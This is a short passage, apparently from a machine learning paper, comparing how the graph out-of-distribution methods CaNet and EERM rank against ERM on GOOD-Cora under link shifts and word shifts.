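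The methods also rank differently on these splits. With a GCN on GOOD-Cora under covariate shift, CaNet beats ERM by 1.6 points when the number of links shifts but trails it by 0.1 points when the words shift. EERM beats ERM by 1.1 points under the link shift and trails it by 2.8 under the word shift. A ranking from planted features is thus even less informative about structural shifts than about feature shifts. Testing both would require a generator that changes edges as well as $X_2$ between environments.
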